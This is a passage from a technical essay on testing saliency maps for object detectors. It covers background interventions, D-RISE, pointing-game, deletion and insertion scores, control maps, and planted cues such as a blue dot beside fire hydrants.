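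This shows that the cues in the drawings are sufficient for the estimator. It is weaker evidence that the estimator relies on them in normal images, because the training rewarded any drawing that led to the right answer. The method also cannot reveal a dependence on the Earth, because the second network drew only the satellite's pixels and everything else was black by design.

Another result suggests that the drawings do reflect something real about the estimator. Legrand and colleagues trained another version of it with a simpler training goal. Its drawings lacked the thin side antennas and contained traces of the solar panels' texture, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that it had overfitted to its synthetic training images. On images of a real mock-up under a lamp that imitated the Sun, its orientation estimates were off by 34.9 degrees on average, compared with 15.5 for the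 original version.

### Replacing the Earth

An intervention is a change made to an image to see whether the detection changes. The tests in this section start with a suspected cause in the scene, so they don't require a saliency map, unlike deletion and insertion tests, which follow the map's ranking of the pixels. A researcher can cover the suspected cause, keep the object and replace its background, or cut the object out and paste it into a different scene.

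In the example of the satellite in front of the Earth, two detectors return the same box for a solar panel with the same confidence. An engineer then edits the image and looks up the confidence of the candidate box that best matches the original. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Image | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Earth replaced with black space | 0.88 | 0.30 |
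| Satellite removed, Earth left in place | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first detector barely relies on the Earth, so a faithful saliency map for its detection would be bright on the satellite and almost dark on the Earth. The second detector relies on both, so a map that highlighted only the satellite would be plausible but unfaithful.

The second detector also shows why a single saliency map can fail to represent the effects of interventions. Replacing the Earth lowers the detector's confidence by 0.60, and removing the satellite lowers it by 0.75. These drops add up to 1.35, more than the original confidence of 0.90, because the detection depends on the combination and either change alone removes most of the confidence. If a saliency method divides the 0.90 between the two regions, at least one region must get less than the drop caused by changing it.

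One edited frame could be a fluke, so the engineer should repeat the test on many frames. It also helps to run the reverse test, adding the Earth behind satellites that were photographed against black space. If the second detector uses the Earth as a cue for panels, its confidence should rise. If it uses the Earth only in combination with a satellite, an image of the Earth alone should not produce false panels.

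### Objects on white, on noise and in the wrong place

Background replacement dates back at least to *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020), which applied it to four detectors. Those detectors are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The test images came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose validation set has 5,000 images and 36,781 annotated objects. In one version, Borji kept all the objects in a photograph in place and removed everything else. In two others, Borji placed each object alone in an image, on either a plain white background or random noise. The scores are mAP in percent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

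| Detector | Original photographs | All objects, no background | One object on white | One object on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| RetinaNet | 40.0 | 39.8 | 33.1 | 32.7 |
| FCOS | 42.8 | 43.6 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |

Removing the background made almost no difference overall, and two of the detectors improved slightly. But the effect differed greatly between small and large objects. For objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, Faster R-CNN scored 21.5 on the original photographs, 17.5 without the background and 7.5 on white. For large objects, the corresponding scores were 46.6, 48.6 and 49.9. Borji concludes that context is critical for recognising small objects.

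The mAP for small objects fell most, from 17.5 to 7.5, when the other objects were removed too. But the detectors also returned a huge number of boxes on the empty backgrounds. FCOS returned 1.3 million on the white images, about 35 for every object. False boxes lower the mAP even if the detector also finds the object, so the fall doesn't by itself show that neighbours matter more than scenery, though they may, as when a plate makes a small fork easier to find.

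The paper's recall figures suggest that this explains much of the fall. On small objects, the mAP of FCOS dropped from 26.5 to 8.5 on white, while its average recall dropped only from 38.8% to 34.2%. The comparison is not quite fair, because high recall is easier when an image contains one object and the detector may return up to 100 boxes. Still, FCOS seems to have found nearly as many of the small objects as before. It mostly lost the ability to rank them above its false boxes. A saliency map made for one correct detection would probably not show that loss.

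Borji also measured how much information the surroundings contain. He trained a classifier to name an object in COCO from the region around it, with the object left out, and it was right 69.7% of the time. Accuracy was 86.7% with the object alone and at most 87.7% with both. So a model could use the surroundings as a shortcut and still name most objects correctly, but they add only about one percentage point when the object is visible. This fits the small effect of removing the background in the table. Even when the background predicts the object well, a given detector may not use it.

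In another test, Borji pasted nine objects, including a bear, a train and a surfboard, into 100 fashion photographs each. Averaged over the four detectors, the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 87.0 for the bear and 6.3 for the surfboard. The detectors may rely on the surrounding sea to find surfboards. Or perhaps the cut-out was just poor, as Borji remarks that the surfboard and the oven, which scored 23.2, seem a little hard for people too. One would need the score for the same surfboard pasted in front of waves to separate the two explanations.

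Pasting an object into a scene can also change what a detector finds elsewhere in it. Borji reproduces an earlier example by Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which Faster R-CNN finds several objects in a living room but misses an elephant pasted into it. In other images from that work, the pasted object caused the detector to relabel or lose unaltered objects. An engineer who pastes a satellite in front of the Earth should therefore check every predicted box, not just the one under study.

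### What else an edit changes

Each of these tests changes more than the researcher intends. An edited image can be as unfamiliar to the detector as one full of black patches. Borji, for example, tested Faster R-CNN on images with the background around the objects removed, and then on each object cropped out of its photograph. The detector scored 35.9 in the first test and 8.4 in the second. Both tests remove the background, but cropping also changes the size of the picture and how much of it the object fills. Someone who had run only the cropping test might have concluded that the detector depended heavily on context.

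The edit can also make the task easier. An object on a white background has a clean outline, which may be why the large objects scored higher there than in the original photographs. Such a gain could hide a drop in score caused by the missing context.

Using more than one filling is an easy precaution. White and noise look very different, yet for each of Borji's detectors the two scores differ by at most 1.4 points, so the overall drop probably wasn't caused by something peculiar to white. The results did not match completely, since FCOS returned 2.3 million boxes on noise and 1.3 million on white.

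How unfamiliar an edited image looks also depends on the scene. Black space is a normal background for a satellite, so replacing the Earth with it produces an image that a chaser might see. In the laboratory frame, painting over the table to match the wall behind it would give a believable image of the room without the table. Removing the satellite is harder, because someone has to make up the part of the Earth behind it. The 0.15 in the invented example is therefore less trustworthy than the 0.88.

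A second difficulty is that the Earth reflects sunlight onto the satellite. Proença and Gao included this in their simulator, which has one light for the Sun and another for the light reflected by the Earth. The simulated Earth in the background has clouds and a shiny ocean. The results they show include good estimates in front of a difficult background and a poor one that they attribute to bad lighting.

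Painting the Earth black in a finished image leaves its light on the panels, while moving the whole scene to a place without the Earth and rendering it again removes both the background and the light. Suppose the first detector's confidence is 0.88 after the painting but only 0.55 after the new rendering (also invented numbers). This detector doesn't use the pixels that show the Earth, so they should be dark in a faithful map. But it depends on the Earth's light on the panels, so the chaser would still have trouble in a darker part of the orbit. No heatmap could show that the Earth is the reason, because the light affects the detector through the panel's pixels. In a simulator, the engineer can separate the two effects by switching the Earth's image and its light on and off independently.

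### When a region helps in one image and hurts in another

An intervention can also give opposite results for the same region, depending on what else is visible. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) showed this in *Seeing Through Distractions*, using image classifiers rather than detectors. They added a red marker to all of the dog images, 30% of the cat images and none of the bird images, then trained two networks to tell the three animals apart. The marker was therefore an imperfect sign of a dog.

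They then took cat images with a marker and divided each into a grid of 64 patches. They covered random selections of the patches outside the marker and measured each network's score for "cat" with and without the marker. For the first network, ResNet-50, the marker raised the cat score by 0.35 on average in the fifth of cases where the visible patches gave the weakest evidence for a cat, and lowered it by 0.37 in the fifth where they gave the strongest. For the second network, a vision transformer, the changes were +0.92 and −1.33. A possible reason is that no bird had a marker, so a marker is mild evidence for a cat when there is little other evidence, but mainly suggests a dog once the cat is clearly visible.

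Nagarajan and colleagues chose the 100 images for each network because the images showed this reversal. The experiment therefore proves that reversals happen, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

Reversals are a problem for any saliency method that sums up a region in one number. The best-known such number is the Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when a region is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the image's regions one by one. The paper compares it with the least core, which also comes from game theory. The least core divides the full image's score among the regions so that every group of regions receives at least the score it achieves by itself. If that is impossible, it minimizes the largest shortfall.

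An invented example shows how the two differ. An image has three regions: a cat's head, the cat's body and a marker. The cat score is 0 when everything is covered, 4 when only the head or only the body is visible, and 10 when both are. The marker adds 2 when it is visible alone or with one part of the cat, but subtracts 2 when the whole cat is visible, so the full image scores 8.

The Shapley value of the marker is the average of its effects with zero, one and two parts of the cat visible:

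$$\phi_{\text{marker}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(2 + 2 - 2) \approx 0.67$$

The least core divides the full image's score of 8 between the parts. The head and body together score 10 and the marker alone scores 2, so at least one side must be assigned less than its own score. The largest shortfall is smallest when the head and body are assigned 8 and the marker 0, which leaves each side 2 short. Covering the marker in the full image raises the score from 8 to 10, which suggests that the marker's contribution is −2.

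All three numbers are correct. A map based on the Shapley value would show the marker as helpful, although removing it from the actual image makes the network more confident. D-RISE, the covering method for detectors described earlier, also averages over thousands of partly covered images, so its maps could mislead in the same way.

The paper reports similar cases in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, one selection of patches without the flames gave a "stove" score of 9.00, and adding the flames lowered it to 7.80. Yet the flames had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core value of 0.85. The least-core value is closer to the flames' effect in that high-scoring context, but it is still positive even though they lowered the score there. Across 354 regions selected for such reversals in ResNet-50, the Shapley value was higher than the least-core value in 82.5% of cases, compared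 with 33.1% among randomly placed regions without a reversal. The two groups were selected in different ways, so the reversal may not be the only reason for the gap.

A chaser's detector always receives complete images, so replacing the Earth in a complete frame is closer to its working conditions than revealing the Earth in a mostly covered one. But even a complete frame may contain weak evidence of a panel, because half of the satellite may lie in deep shadow. A bright Earth behind it might then help the detector to find the panel, even if it slightly lowers the confidence for a panel in full sunlight. An engineer who averaged over both kinds of frame could miss these opposite effects. It would be safer to replace the Earth in sunlit and shadowed frames separately and report both results.

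## Scoring maps against object outlines on everyday photographs

Unlike an engineer who replaces the Earth in a frame to test a suspected cause of the detector's output, researchers who propose a new saliency method usually have no particular cause in mind. They want a score that covers thousands of images. Many of them use COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that Borji used, because people have already outlined each object in it. The outlines make it easy to check whether a map is bright on the object. Checking whether the bright region mattered to the detector requires running the detector many more times, and it can rank the methods differently.

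Petsiuk and colleagues did both for D-RISE, the covering method described earlier. Researchers still compare newer methods with D-RISE, so it helps to know exactly how it makes a map.

### How D-RISE builds a map

Suppose a detector has found a pair of skis on a snowy slope, and someone wants to know why. D-RISE has four steps:

1. Write the target detection as a list of numbers: the corners of the box, an objectness of 1, and class probabilities of 1 for "skis" and 0 for everything else.
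2. Make a mask. Start from a coarse grid, typically 16 × 16, and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blend the borders between cells, and crop it at a random offset so that the borders fall in different places each time.
3. Black out the hidden parts, run the detector, and use the best similarity score among the candidate boxes as the mask's weight.
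4. Repeat this for 5,000 masks and add up the weighted masks.

The similarity between the target *t* and a candidate *j* is a product of three numbers:

$$s(t, j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

Here *L* stands for the box, *P* for the class probabilities and *O* for the objectness. The middle term measures class agreement and is 1 if the two lists of probabilities have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common.

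Suppose one mask hides the tip of the left ski, and the detector returns two candidates nearby. The first scores 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432, as in the earlier example. The second fits the box better, with an IoU of 0.8, but the detector now labels it "snowboard", so its class agreement is only 0.3. With the same objectness of 0.8, it scores 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.192. The mask's weight is the higher score, 0.432.

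Apart from a constant factor, the finished map gives each pixel the average weight of the masks that left it visible. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the average weight is 0.8 when both the skis and the ski poles are visible, 0.5 with only the skis, 0.1 with only the poles and 0 with neither, and that the four cases are equally common. A pixel on the skis gets (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, and a pixel on the poles gets (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45. A patch of snow that has no effect gets the average of all four cases, 0.35.

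So an irrelevant region has a value of 0.35 on a raw D-RISE map, not zero. The further a region's value is from 0.35, the more the region matters, and a region below 0.35 makes the detection worse when it is visible. Heatmap colours easily hide this, because software usually shows the lowest value as dark blue, whatever that value is.

The target doesn't have to be an object the detector returned. Petsiuk and colleagues used a box drawn by annotators to make a map for a backpack that their detector had missed, and the straps were bright in the map. They infer that the detector had picked up the straps as evidence of a backpack but discarded the detection at a later stage, for example when it removed overlapping boxes. Gradient methods can't make such a map because they need an existing output to start from.

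### The pointing game, deletion and insertion

The pointing game tests whether the brightest point of a saliency map lies inside the annotated object. A map that passes counts as a hit, and the final score is the share of hits. Researchers define the object's area by either its rectangular box or its exact outline.

Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the detection's score falls. The result is the area under the curve of that score against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. Suppose each step deletes a quarter of the pixels (real tests use finer steps), and the score goes from 1 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area is 0.25. With a map that ranks the snow higher than the skis, the score might go from 1 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, for an area of 0.625. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked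 pixels first, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues adapted both tests to detectors by tracking the similarity score from the formula above.

The scored maps cover all the detections YOLOv3 made on COCO's validation images. "Gradient" is the plain slope of the class score with respect to each pixel.

| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
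|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.0464 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.0762 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.0440 | 0.562 |

D-RISE has the best score in every column, but by very different margins. On the pointing game with boxes, it scores 0.966 to Gradient's 0.730. On deletion, where lower is better, it scores 0.0440 to Gradient's 0.0464, a difference of about 5%. The brightest point of a Gradient map lies outside the box for more than a quarter of the detections, yet deleting pixels in Gradient's order destroys the detection almost as fast as deleting them in D-RISE's order. The pointing game and deletion evidently measure different things. D-RISE has a clearer lead on insertion, so its maps are probably more faithful, but the size of that advantage could not have been predicted from the pointing game.

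The deletion scores may also be close because these detections are easy to destroy. If a score fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, an area of 0.044 would mean that the detection was gone after the first 9% of the pixels were deleted. Many different deletion orders might achieve that. Deleting pixels at random would show how fragile the detections are, but the comparison includes only these three methods.

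Grad-CAM's low score on the pointing game reveals a real fault. Its maps highlight similar objects together, as in the group photograph described earlier, so the brightest point for one person may be on someone else. The tester can use the annotation to identify which detection the map belongs to, and a map whose brightest point is on the wrong person has probably failed to explain the right one. This is a good use of the pointing game, and it doesn't assume that the detector ignores the background.

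### Ski poles and a television in the wrong place

The pointing game is misleading when a detector relies on useful context outside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph in which the D-RISE map for a pair of skis highlights the ski poles, which are outside the skis' box. Their average map for sinks was bright at the tap. Such context helps a detector because poles and taps are larger or more distinctive than a thin ski or a white basin. If the brightest point of a map falls on the poles, the pointing game counts a miss, even if the map correctly shows what the detector relied on.

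Context can also mislead a detector. In another photograph, the detector labelled a television "microwave". Petsiuk and colleagues made D-RISE maps for the correct and wrong labels, then subtracted them to find the regions that favoured "microwave". In the text, they attribute the error to the television's surroundings. In the figure's caption, however, they write that the model confused the television's panel with a microwave's, which would place the cause inside the object.

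The map did not settle which of the two accounts is right, even for its inventors. Pasting the same television into a living room would help test them. The detector should recognise it there if the surroundings caused the error, but should still call it a microwave if the panel did. Training on more photographs of televisions in kitchens would help if the surroundings were the cause, but perhaps not if the panel was.

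Scoring maps this way assumes that the model uses only the object, as Petsiuk and colleagues warn. They say that a faithful map for a biased model, such as one they trained on images with a blue dot added beside fire hydrants, should highlight the context that matters to the model. But the assumption also seems to fail for their ordinary COCO detectors, at least for skis and sinks. If so, a perfectly faithful method would score below 1 on the pointing game, by an unknown amount.

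This changes how to read D-RISE's pointing score of 0.966, which means that the brightest point lies outside the box for 3.4% of detections. Some of these maps are presumably noisy. Others may show the detector relying on something its users would like to know about. A researcher who tunes a method to raise its pointing score will tend to remove both kinds of map.

### A bright spot in the middle of every box

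A saliency map can score highly without reflecting the detector's reasons. As an extreme example, a "saliency method" could draw a small bright spot at the centre of the predicted box without masking any pixels, computing gradients or using feature maps.

On the pointing game with boxes, the spot would score 1.0 on detections that count as correct at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. If the IoU exceeds 0.5, the annotated box covers more than half the area of the predicted box. Their overlap must then be more than half as wide and more than half as high as the predicted box, so it includes the centre. D-RISE scored 0.966, but that was on all of YOLOv3's detections, so the comparison isn't exact. With outlines, the spot would miss objects that have a gap in the middle, such as a bicycle frame or an open chair.

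The spot is also the same whether the detector relies on the ski poles or ignores them, and it scores a hit either way. A faithful map of a detector that relies on the poles could well be brightest on the poles, which would score a miss, and anyone who chose a method by its pointing score would choose the spot.

The spot might also do fairly well on deletion, because removing pixels from the centre of the box outwards soon wipes out most of the object, and few detectors can still find it after that. A good deletion score alone therefore doesn't prove that a method has found anything specific to the detector, and the score also has to be better than the spot's.

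In *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a student project with the German Aerospace Center, Ben Hassine (2025) trained YOLOv11 to find vehicles in aerial photographs and compared several saliency methods on it. One was HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient at the same place. In YOLOv11, the confidence of a box comes from a single cell of the last grid, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the HiResCAM map shrinks to a small blob near the centre of the box.

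Nearly all of these blobs would be hits in the pointing game. But plain HiResCAM got a negative score on a metric that combines insertion and deletion, and Ben Hassine rejected the method as unreliable. Vehicles in these images are often tiny, and the blob misses most of what the detector used. Judging by the other maps, the detector also used roofs, shadows and parts of the surroundings.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) formally required comparison with such empty maps. Their model classifies whole photographs from marketplace reviews as real or AI-generated, rather than detecting objects. They wanted heatmaps that a moderator could show to a customer whose refund was refused. They tested seventeen maps, including two controls that don't use the model: a blob at the centre of the image and a drawing of the image's edges. An eighteenth map, made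 of random noise, was the baseline.

The team knew which region an AI tool had been asked to edit in 200 photographs, so they could measure how much each map overlapped with that region. They also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much further the model's score fell than when they blurred the random map's highest-ranked regions. The table shows the controls and two of the other maps, occlusion and pool decomposition. Occlusion blurs one square of the image at a time. Pool decomposition, one of the team's own methods, estimates how much each patch adds to the model's internal summary of the image.

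| Map | Peak inside the edit | Overlap with the edit | Extra fall in the model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.075 | 0.170 | baseline |
| Centre blob | 0.560 | 0.462 | +0.037 (−0.055 to +0.098) |
| Edge drawing | 0.650 | 0.380 | +0.015 (−0.009 to +0.040) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | +0.176 (+0.139 to +0.220) |
| Pool decomposition | 0.240 | 0.138 | +0.045 (+0.019 to +0.073) |

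The edge drawing scored highest in the pointing game among the maps that worked on every photograph. Neither it nor the centre blob had a demonstrable advantage over noise when the team blurred the image, and the centre blob did worse than noise on a separate set of 60 fully generated photographs. By contrast, pool decomposition overlapped with the edit less than random noise did, but the regions it highlighted had a measurable effect on the model.

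The centre blob scored well partly because large edits nearly always cover the middle of the picture. Its overlap was 0.290 on the 58 photographs with small edits and 0.925 on the 8 with the largest. The problem is worse on COCO because the detector's own box indicates where the object is, while a blob in the middle of the image is only a guess. The appropriate control for a detector is therefore a spot in the middle of the box.

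Kuturin and colleagues accept a map only if its advantage over the best control is clearly above zero. They found that whether a map passes depends on the model as well as the method. No map beat random noise on an earlier version of their classifier, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. The score was already low and hardly moved, so a map had little to explain. The same is likely to happen with a detector's least confident boxes, and most studies avoid the problem by explaining only confident detections.

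### What "better" has meant since 2024

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe research on explaining detectors as still limited compared with work on classifiers. Many methods since D-RISE keep its similarity score and change the shape of the masks. Papers present each new method as better, but "better" can refer to closeness to the object, the effect on the output, or both.

Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, introduced D-MFPP, which hides irregular patches of similar pixels instead of grid cells. They also fixed a weakness in the deletion test. A simple version for detectors tracks the highest score of any box with the right label. Deleting one battery from a picture of several leaves that score high because the others remain. Their version, D-Deletion, counts only boxes that also overlap the target. Lower scores are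 better, and the same D-RISE maps of individual batteries got a poor 0.621 on the simple test but an excellent 0.031 on D-Deletion.

On photographs of people working next to a robot arm, with 5,000 masks, D-MFPP put 16.1% of its maps' brightness inside the box, compared with 10.7% for D-RISE. D-MFPP's peak was always in the box, and D-RISE's was there 94% of the time. D-RISE did slightly better on D-Deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.044 to D-MFPP's 0.047 with 5,000 masks and 0.039 to 0.047 with 10,000. So with many masks, D-MFPP was better at placing brightness inside the box but not on D-Deletion. With only 500 masks, it was better on both, with a D-Deletion score of 0.051 against 0.070. These results come from 18 test images, and the battery set has only 7, so the small differences could easily vanish in a larger test.

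The two measures disagree more sharply for one method in the same study, which slid a small square across the image and recorded what happened when the square hid each place. In one setting, 97.7% of the brightness in its maps was inside the box, far more than for any rival, but its D-Deletion score was 0.232, about five times as high as D-RISE's. The comparison is imperfect because the method failed to produce maps for the people in the images, and Andres and colleagues left those cases out. Still, a reader choosing by brightness alone would have picked maps with a much smaller effect on the detector than D-RISE's.

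In *D-CRISP* (2025), Andres and Del Ser moved the comparison to COCO's 5,000 validation images and a newer detector, YOLOv8. Their method, D-CRISP, mixes random grid masks with masks made of irregular patches. D-CLOSE, from *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, uses patches of several sizes and merges the resulting maps.

| Method | D-Deletion (lower is better) | D-Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game, box | Brightness inside the box |
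|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.228 | 0.831 | 0.911 | 13.2% |
| D-MFPP | 0.118 | 0.858 | 0.984 | 14.4% |
| D-CLOSE | 0.139 | 0.856 | 0.974 | 48.4% |
| D-CRISP, 25% random masks | 0.119 | 0.859 | 0.974 | 13.8% |

All three newer methods are better than D-RISE in both senses. This is much stronger evidence for irregular patches than the 18 images were. D-CRISP and D-MFPP tie in the table, and D-CRISP's main advantage over D-MFPP is that it can reuse its random masks for every image.

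The size of D-RISE's deficit depends on how the scores are averaged. People make up about 30% of the annotated objects. When Andres and Del Ser gave every class equal weight regardless of how many objects it contained, D-RISE's D-Deletion score improved from 0.228 to 0.101, and D-MFPP's from 0.118 to 0.075. Crowds may be part of the reason, because Andres and Del Ser's version of the test accepts any box of the right class that overlaps the target at all, so a neighbour's box can still count after the target's own box has disappeared.

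The last column is the least reliable. D-CLOSE seems three times as focused as the others, but Andres and Del Ser caution that this score favours brightness spread broadly over the box, and that D-CLOSE gives extra weight to its largest patches. The score also depends on how a method treats irrelevant regions. In the invented skiing example, suppose the skis fill their box and cover 10% of the image, the poles cover 5% and the snow covers the rest. With values of 0.65, 0.45 and 0.35 respectively, only 17% of the total brightness is inside the box.

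Subtracting 0.35 from every pixel's value lowers the snow to zero and raises the share inside the box to 86%. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, so the pointing game, deletion and insertion scores can't change. Ben Hassine notes that D-CLOSE's merging step keeps only the regions that helped the detection, which could have a similar effect.

Irregular patches can also bring a map closer to the object regardless of what the detector is doing, because their borders follow visible edges and so tend to give the map object-shaped regions. In one COCO photograph, YOLOv8 found a person reflected in a mirror. The patch-based methods tended to highlight the whole mirror, though the person filled less than 30% of it, while D-RISE highlighted mainly the head. Andres and Del Ser consider D-RISE's map more meaningful here. They may be right, but the detector could have used the mirror as context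 for finding the reflection, and only an image with the mirror's frame painted out would show whether it did.

For Ben Hassine's own method, "better" means a larger effect on the output. The method starts from the few grid cells that HiResCAM highlights, computes which pixels of the photograph influence each cell, and combines the results. It scored between 0.589 and 0.868 on the combined insertion and deletion measure, matching or exceeding the covering methods. Those methods need 1,000 to 5,000 runs of the detector for each map, and this method took about a tenth of their time or less.

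The project also shows that the parts of a map outside the object can be useful. YOLOv11 had missed a car next to a building. Ben Hassine made a D-RISE map for the missing box, and the building appeared in dark blue, which meant that it lowered the score when visible. After Ben Hassine covered the building with black pixels, the detector found the car with a confidence of 0.51. The pointing game uses only the brightest point, so it would have left out the dark region that led to this discovery.

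In *SAM-Sode*, Tan, Yan and colleagues (2026) use "better" in the other sense. Their detector finds tiny bacteria in images with electronic circuits in the background, and they found that ordinary maps were either scattered into dots or blurred over the whole box. They pass the points that a map highlights, together with the predicted box, to SAM 3, a general model that outlines objects in images. SAM 3 turns each point into a region, and the method keeps only the points whose regions fit the annotated box well and contrast with the surrounding pixels.

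The resulting maps follow the outlines of the bacteria closely, and the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "faithful explanations". The evidence is a set of example pictures in which the background has gone dark. But the method removes whatever doesn't fit the object, so it would produce a similar picture for a detector that relied on the circuits in the background. Such reliance is plausible because Tan and colleagues divided 2,524 images from 91 videos at random into training and test sets. Frames from one video probably share much of their background, so a detector that had learned parts of the circuits could still do well in testing. Heat on the circuits would be the first sign of this, but SAM-Sode filters it out. SAM-Sode is useful for drawing bacteria, but someone who wants to know why the detector found them should look at the map before the filtering.

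### When the test images are full of holes

Deletion and insertion have the same weakness as covering methods, since a detection may vanish only because the edited picture is unlike the detector's training images. The test would then measure how much the edits based on each map damage the image, which varies between maps.

This could explain the near-tie between Gradient and D-RISE on deletion. Gradient maps tend to be scattered, so deleting their brightest pixels leaves small holes across a large area and disrupts the texture throughout it. D-RISE maps are smooth, so deleting their brightest pixels removes one compact region. Scattered pixels would also be a poor starting point for rebuilding an object, which fits Gradient's lower insertion score. One test would be to shuffle the values of a Gradient map among neighbouring pixels. If the shuffled map did as well on deletion as the original,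 Gradient's deletion score would be due to the scatter of the deleted pixels.

Defenders of these tests can reply that every method is tested with the same kind of damage, so the differences between methods are still informative. This argument is strongest when the control makes holes of the same shape as the map being tested. Random noise is a fair control for a scattered map, and the spot at the centre of the box is a fairer one for a smooth map. Kuturin and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem by removing patches of equal size for every method.

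Another reply is to repeat the test with a different filling, as Borji did with white and noise, but the result doesn't always hold. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced the blur with the image's average colour in tests on their earlier classifier, the advantage of their region-based maps over random noise changed sign. They also point out that occlusion builds its maps by blurring, which gives it an advantage in a test that blurs. D-RISE has a similar advantage in any test that blacks out pixels.

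Researchers can also retrain the model on images with holes, so that holes are no longer unfamiliar input. But the retrained model may rely on different evidence from the original model, which is the one that needed explaining. Retraining a detector for every saliency method and every amount of deletion also takes a lot of computation.

The objection is weaker when covering something strengthens a detection. A strange picture should lower the detector's confidence, yet the detector found Ben Hassine's missed car after the building was covered in black. The fill colour still matters, because the detector relied heavily on vehicles' shadows and a black patch beside a car looks rather like one. Covering the building with the grey of the road would show whether the detection depended on removing the building or on adding a dark shape.

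The best filling for a removed region is what the camera would have seen if the region's contents had not been there. Kuturin and colleagues mention earlier methods that replace a region with pixels from another real image. For an edited photograph, the original is a natural source of those pixels. COCO has no second photograph of the same skier without the poles, so the snow behind them has to be invented.

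## A blue dot planted beside every fire hydrant

COCO doesn't list the cues that a detector learns from its photographs, so nobody can say for certain whether a saliency map that highlights the ski poles is right. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore added cues of their own. In every COCO image with a fire hydrant, they drew a blue dot at the top left corner of the hydrant's box, and in every image with a stop sign, they drew a yellow dot at the top right corner of the sign's box. They then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data.

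The detector came to depend partly on the dots. On ordinary test images without dots, its mAP was lower by a relative 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, but did not fall for the other classes. The hydrant loss would lower a score of 0.70 to 0.62, so the detector could still find hydrants fairly well without the dot.

Petsiuk and colleagues then moved the dot around in test images. When the dot was far from a hydrant, the detector could falsely detect a hydrant in the background, and in one image it labelled a real hydrant "bottle". When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower, presumably because the detector had learned that the box starts at the dot. If the dot moves 30 pixels into a box 100 pixels wide and the left edge follows it, the IoU drops to 0.70.

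### Why the dot makes a better test than an outline

The D-RISE map for the false hydrant was bright at the dot. The pointing game couldn't be applied because there was no annotated hydrant. But the researchers had trained the detector to associate the dot with hydrants, and it detected a hydrant where they added a dot, so they had evidence about its behaviour that didn't come from any saliency map.

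The same evidence can expose a bad map of a real hydrant. If the dot caused the detection but the map stays on the hydrant, the map is plausible but wrong, yet it would score perfectly against the hydrant's outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) expect a map to stay on the object, assuming that the detector performs well and the context doesn't fool it. Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately made this assumption false. Their test would also catch the "saliency method" that merely draws a spot in the middle of every box, since the dot sits at a corner.

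One of the stop-sign images provides a useful control because the detector found the real stop sign and also returned a false one, on a blue sign beneath it. Only the map for the false stop sign highlighted the yellow dot, so D-RISE wasn't simply highlighting the most conspicuous mark in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that the detection of the real stop sign did not rely on the dot. That may be true, but they infer it from the map they are testing. Erasing the dot and checking the detector's confidence in the real sign would have provided independent evidence.

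The cause is less clear for the hydrant that the detector labeled a "bottle". Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the error in the text to the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle top, but their figure caption says the maps correctly point to the blue dot as a reason for the errors. Both could be right. Without a dot in the usual place, the detector may have relied on the hydrant's shape and mistaken it for a bottle. Moving the dot back to the corner would test this.

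### What the dot leaves open

The paper's introduction presents the dots as a way to measure how well a saliency method discovers planted biases, but the results are a few example maps and an average map for each of the two classes. These maps show that D-RISE can find a planted cue. The paper doesn't report how often D-RISE highlighted the dot in dot-driven detections, and it doesn't include the same maps for Grad-CAM or Gradient, so we don't know whether a method that needs less compute would do as well.

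The correct map is also only partly known, because the detector can use the dot and the hydrant together. Suppose a researcher makes four versions of an image and records the detector's confidence in the hydrant's box for each one (the numbers are invented).

| | Dot present | Dot absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hydrant present** | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| **Hydrant absent** | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The dot adds 0.58 when the hydrant is absent and only 0.10 when it is present. A faithful map of the false hydrant should therefore be bright at the dot, while a faithful map of a real hydrant might barely show it. A map of a real hydrant that leaves the dot dark is therefore not necessarily a failure. Much like the real detector, this one would lose little accuracy on unmarked images and still return false hydrants.

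With the narrower box, the dot affects the position of the left edge, perhaps without affecting the label. D-RISE multiplies agreement in position and agreement in class into a single score, so its map can't show which of them the dot changed. Separate maps for each coordinate, like those of Zhao and Chan, would suit this case better.

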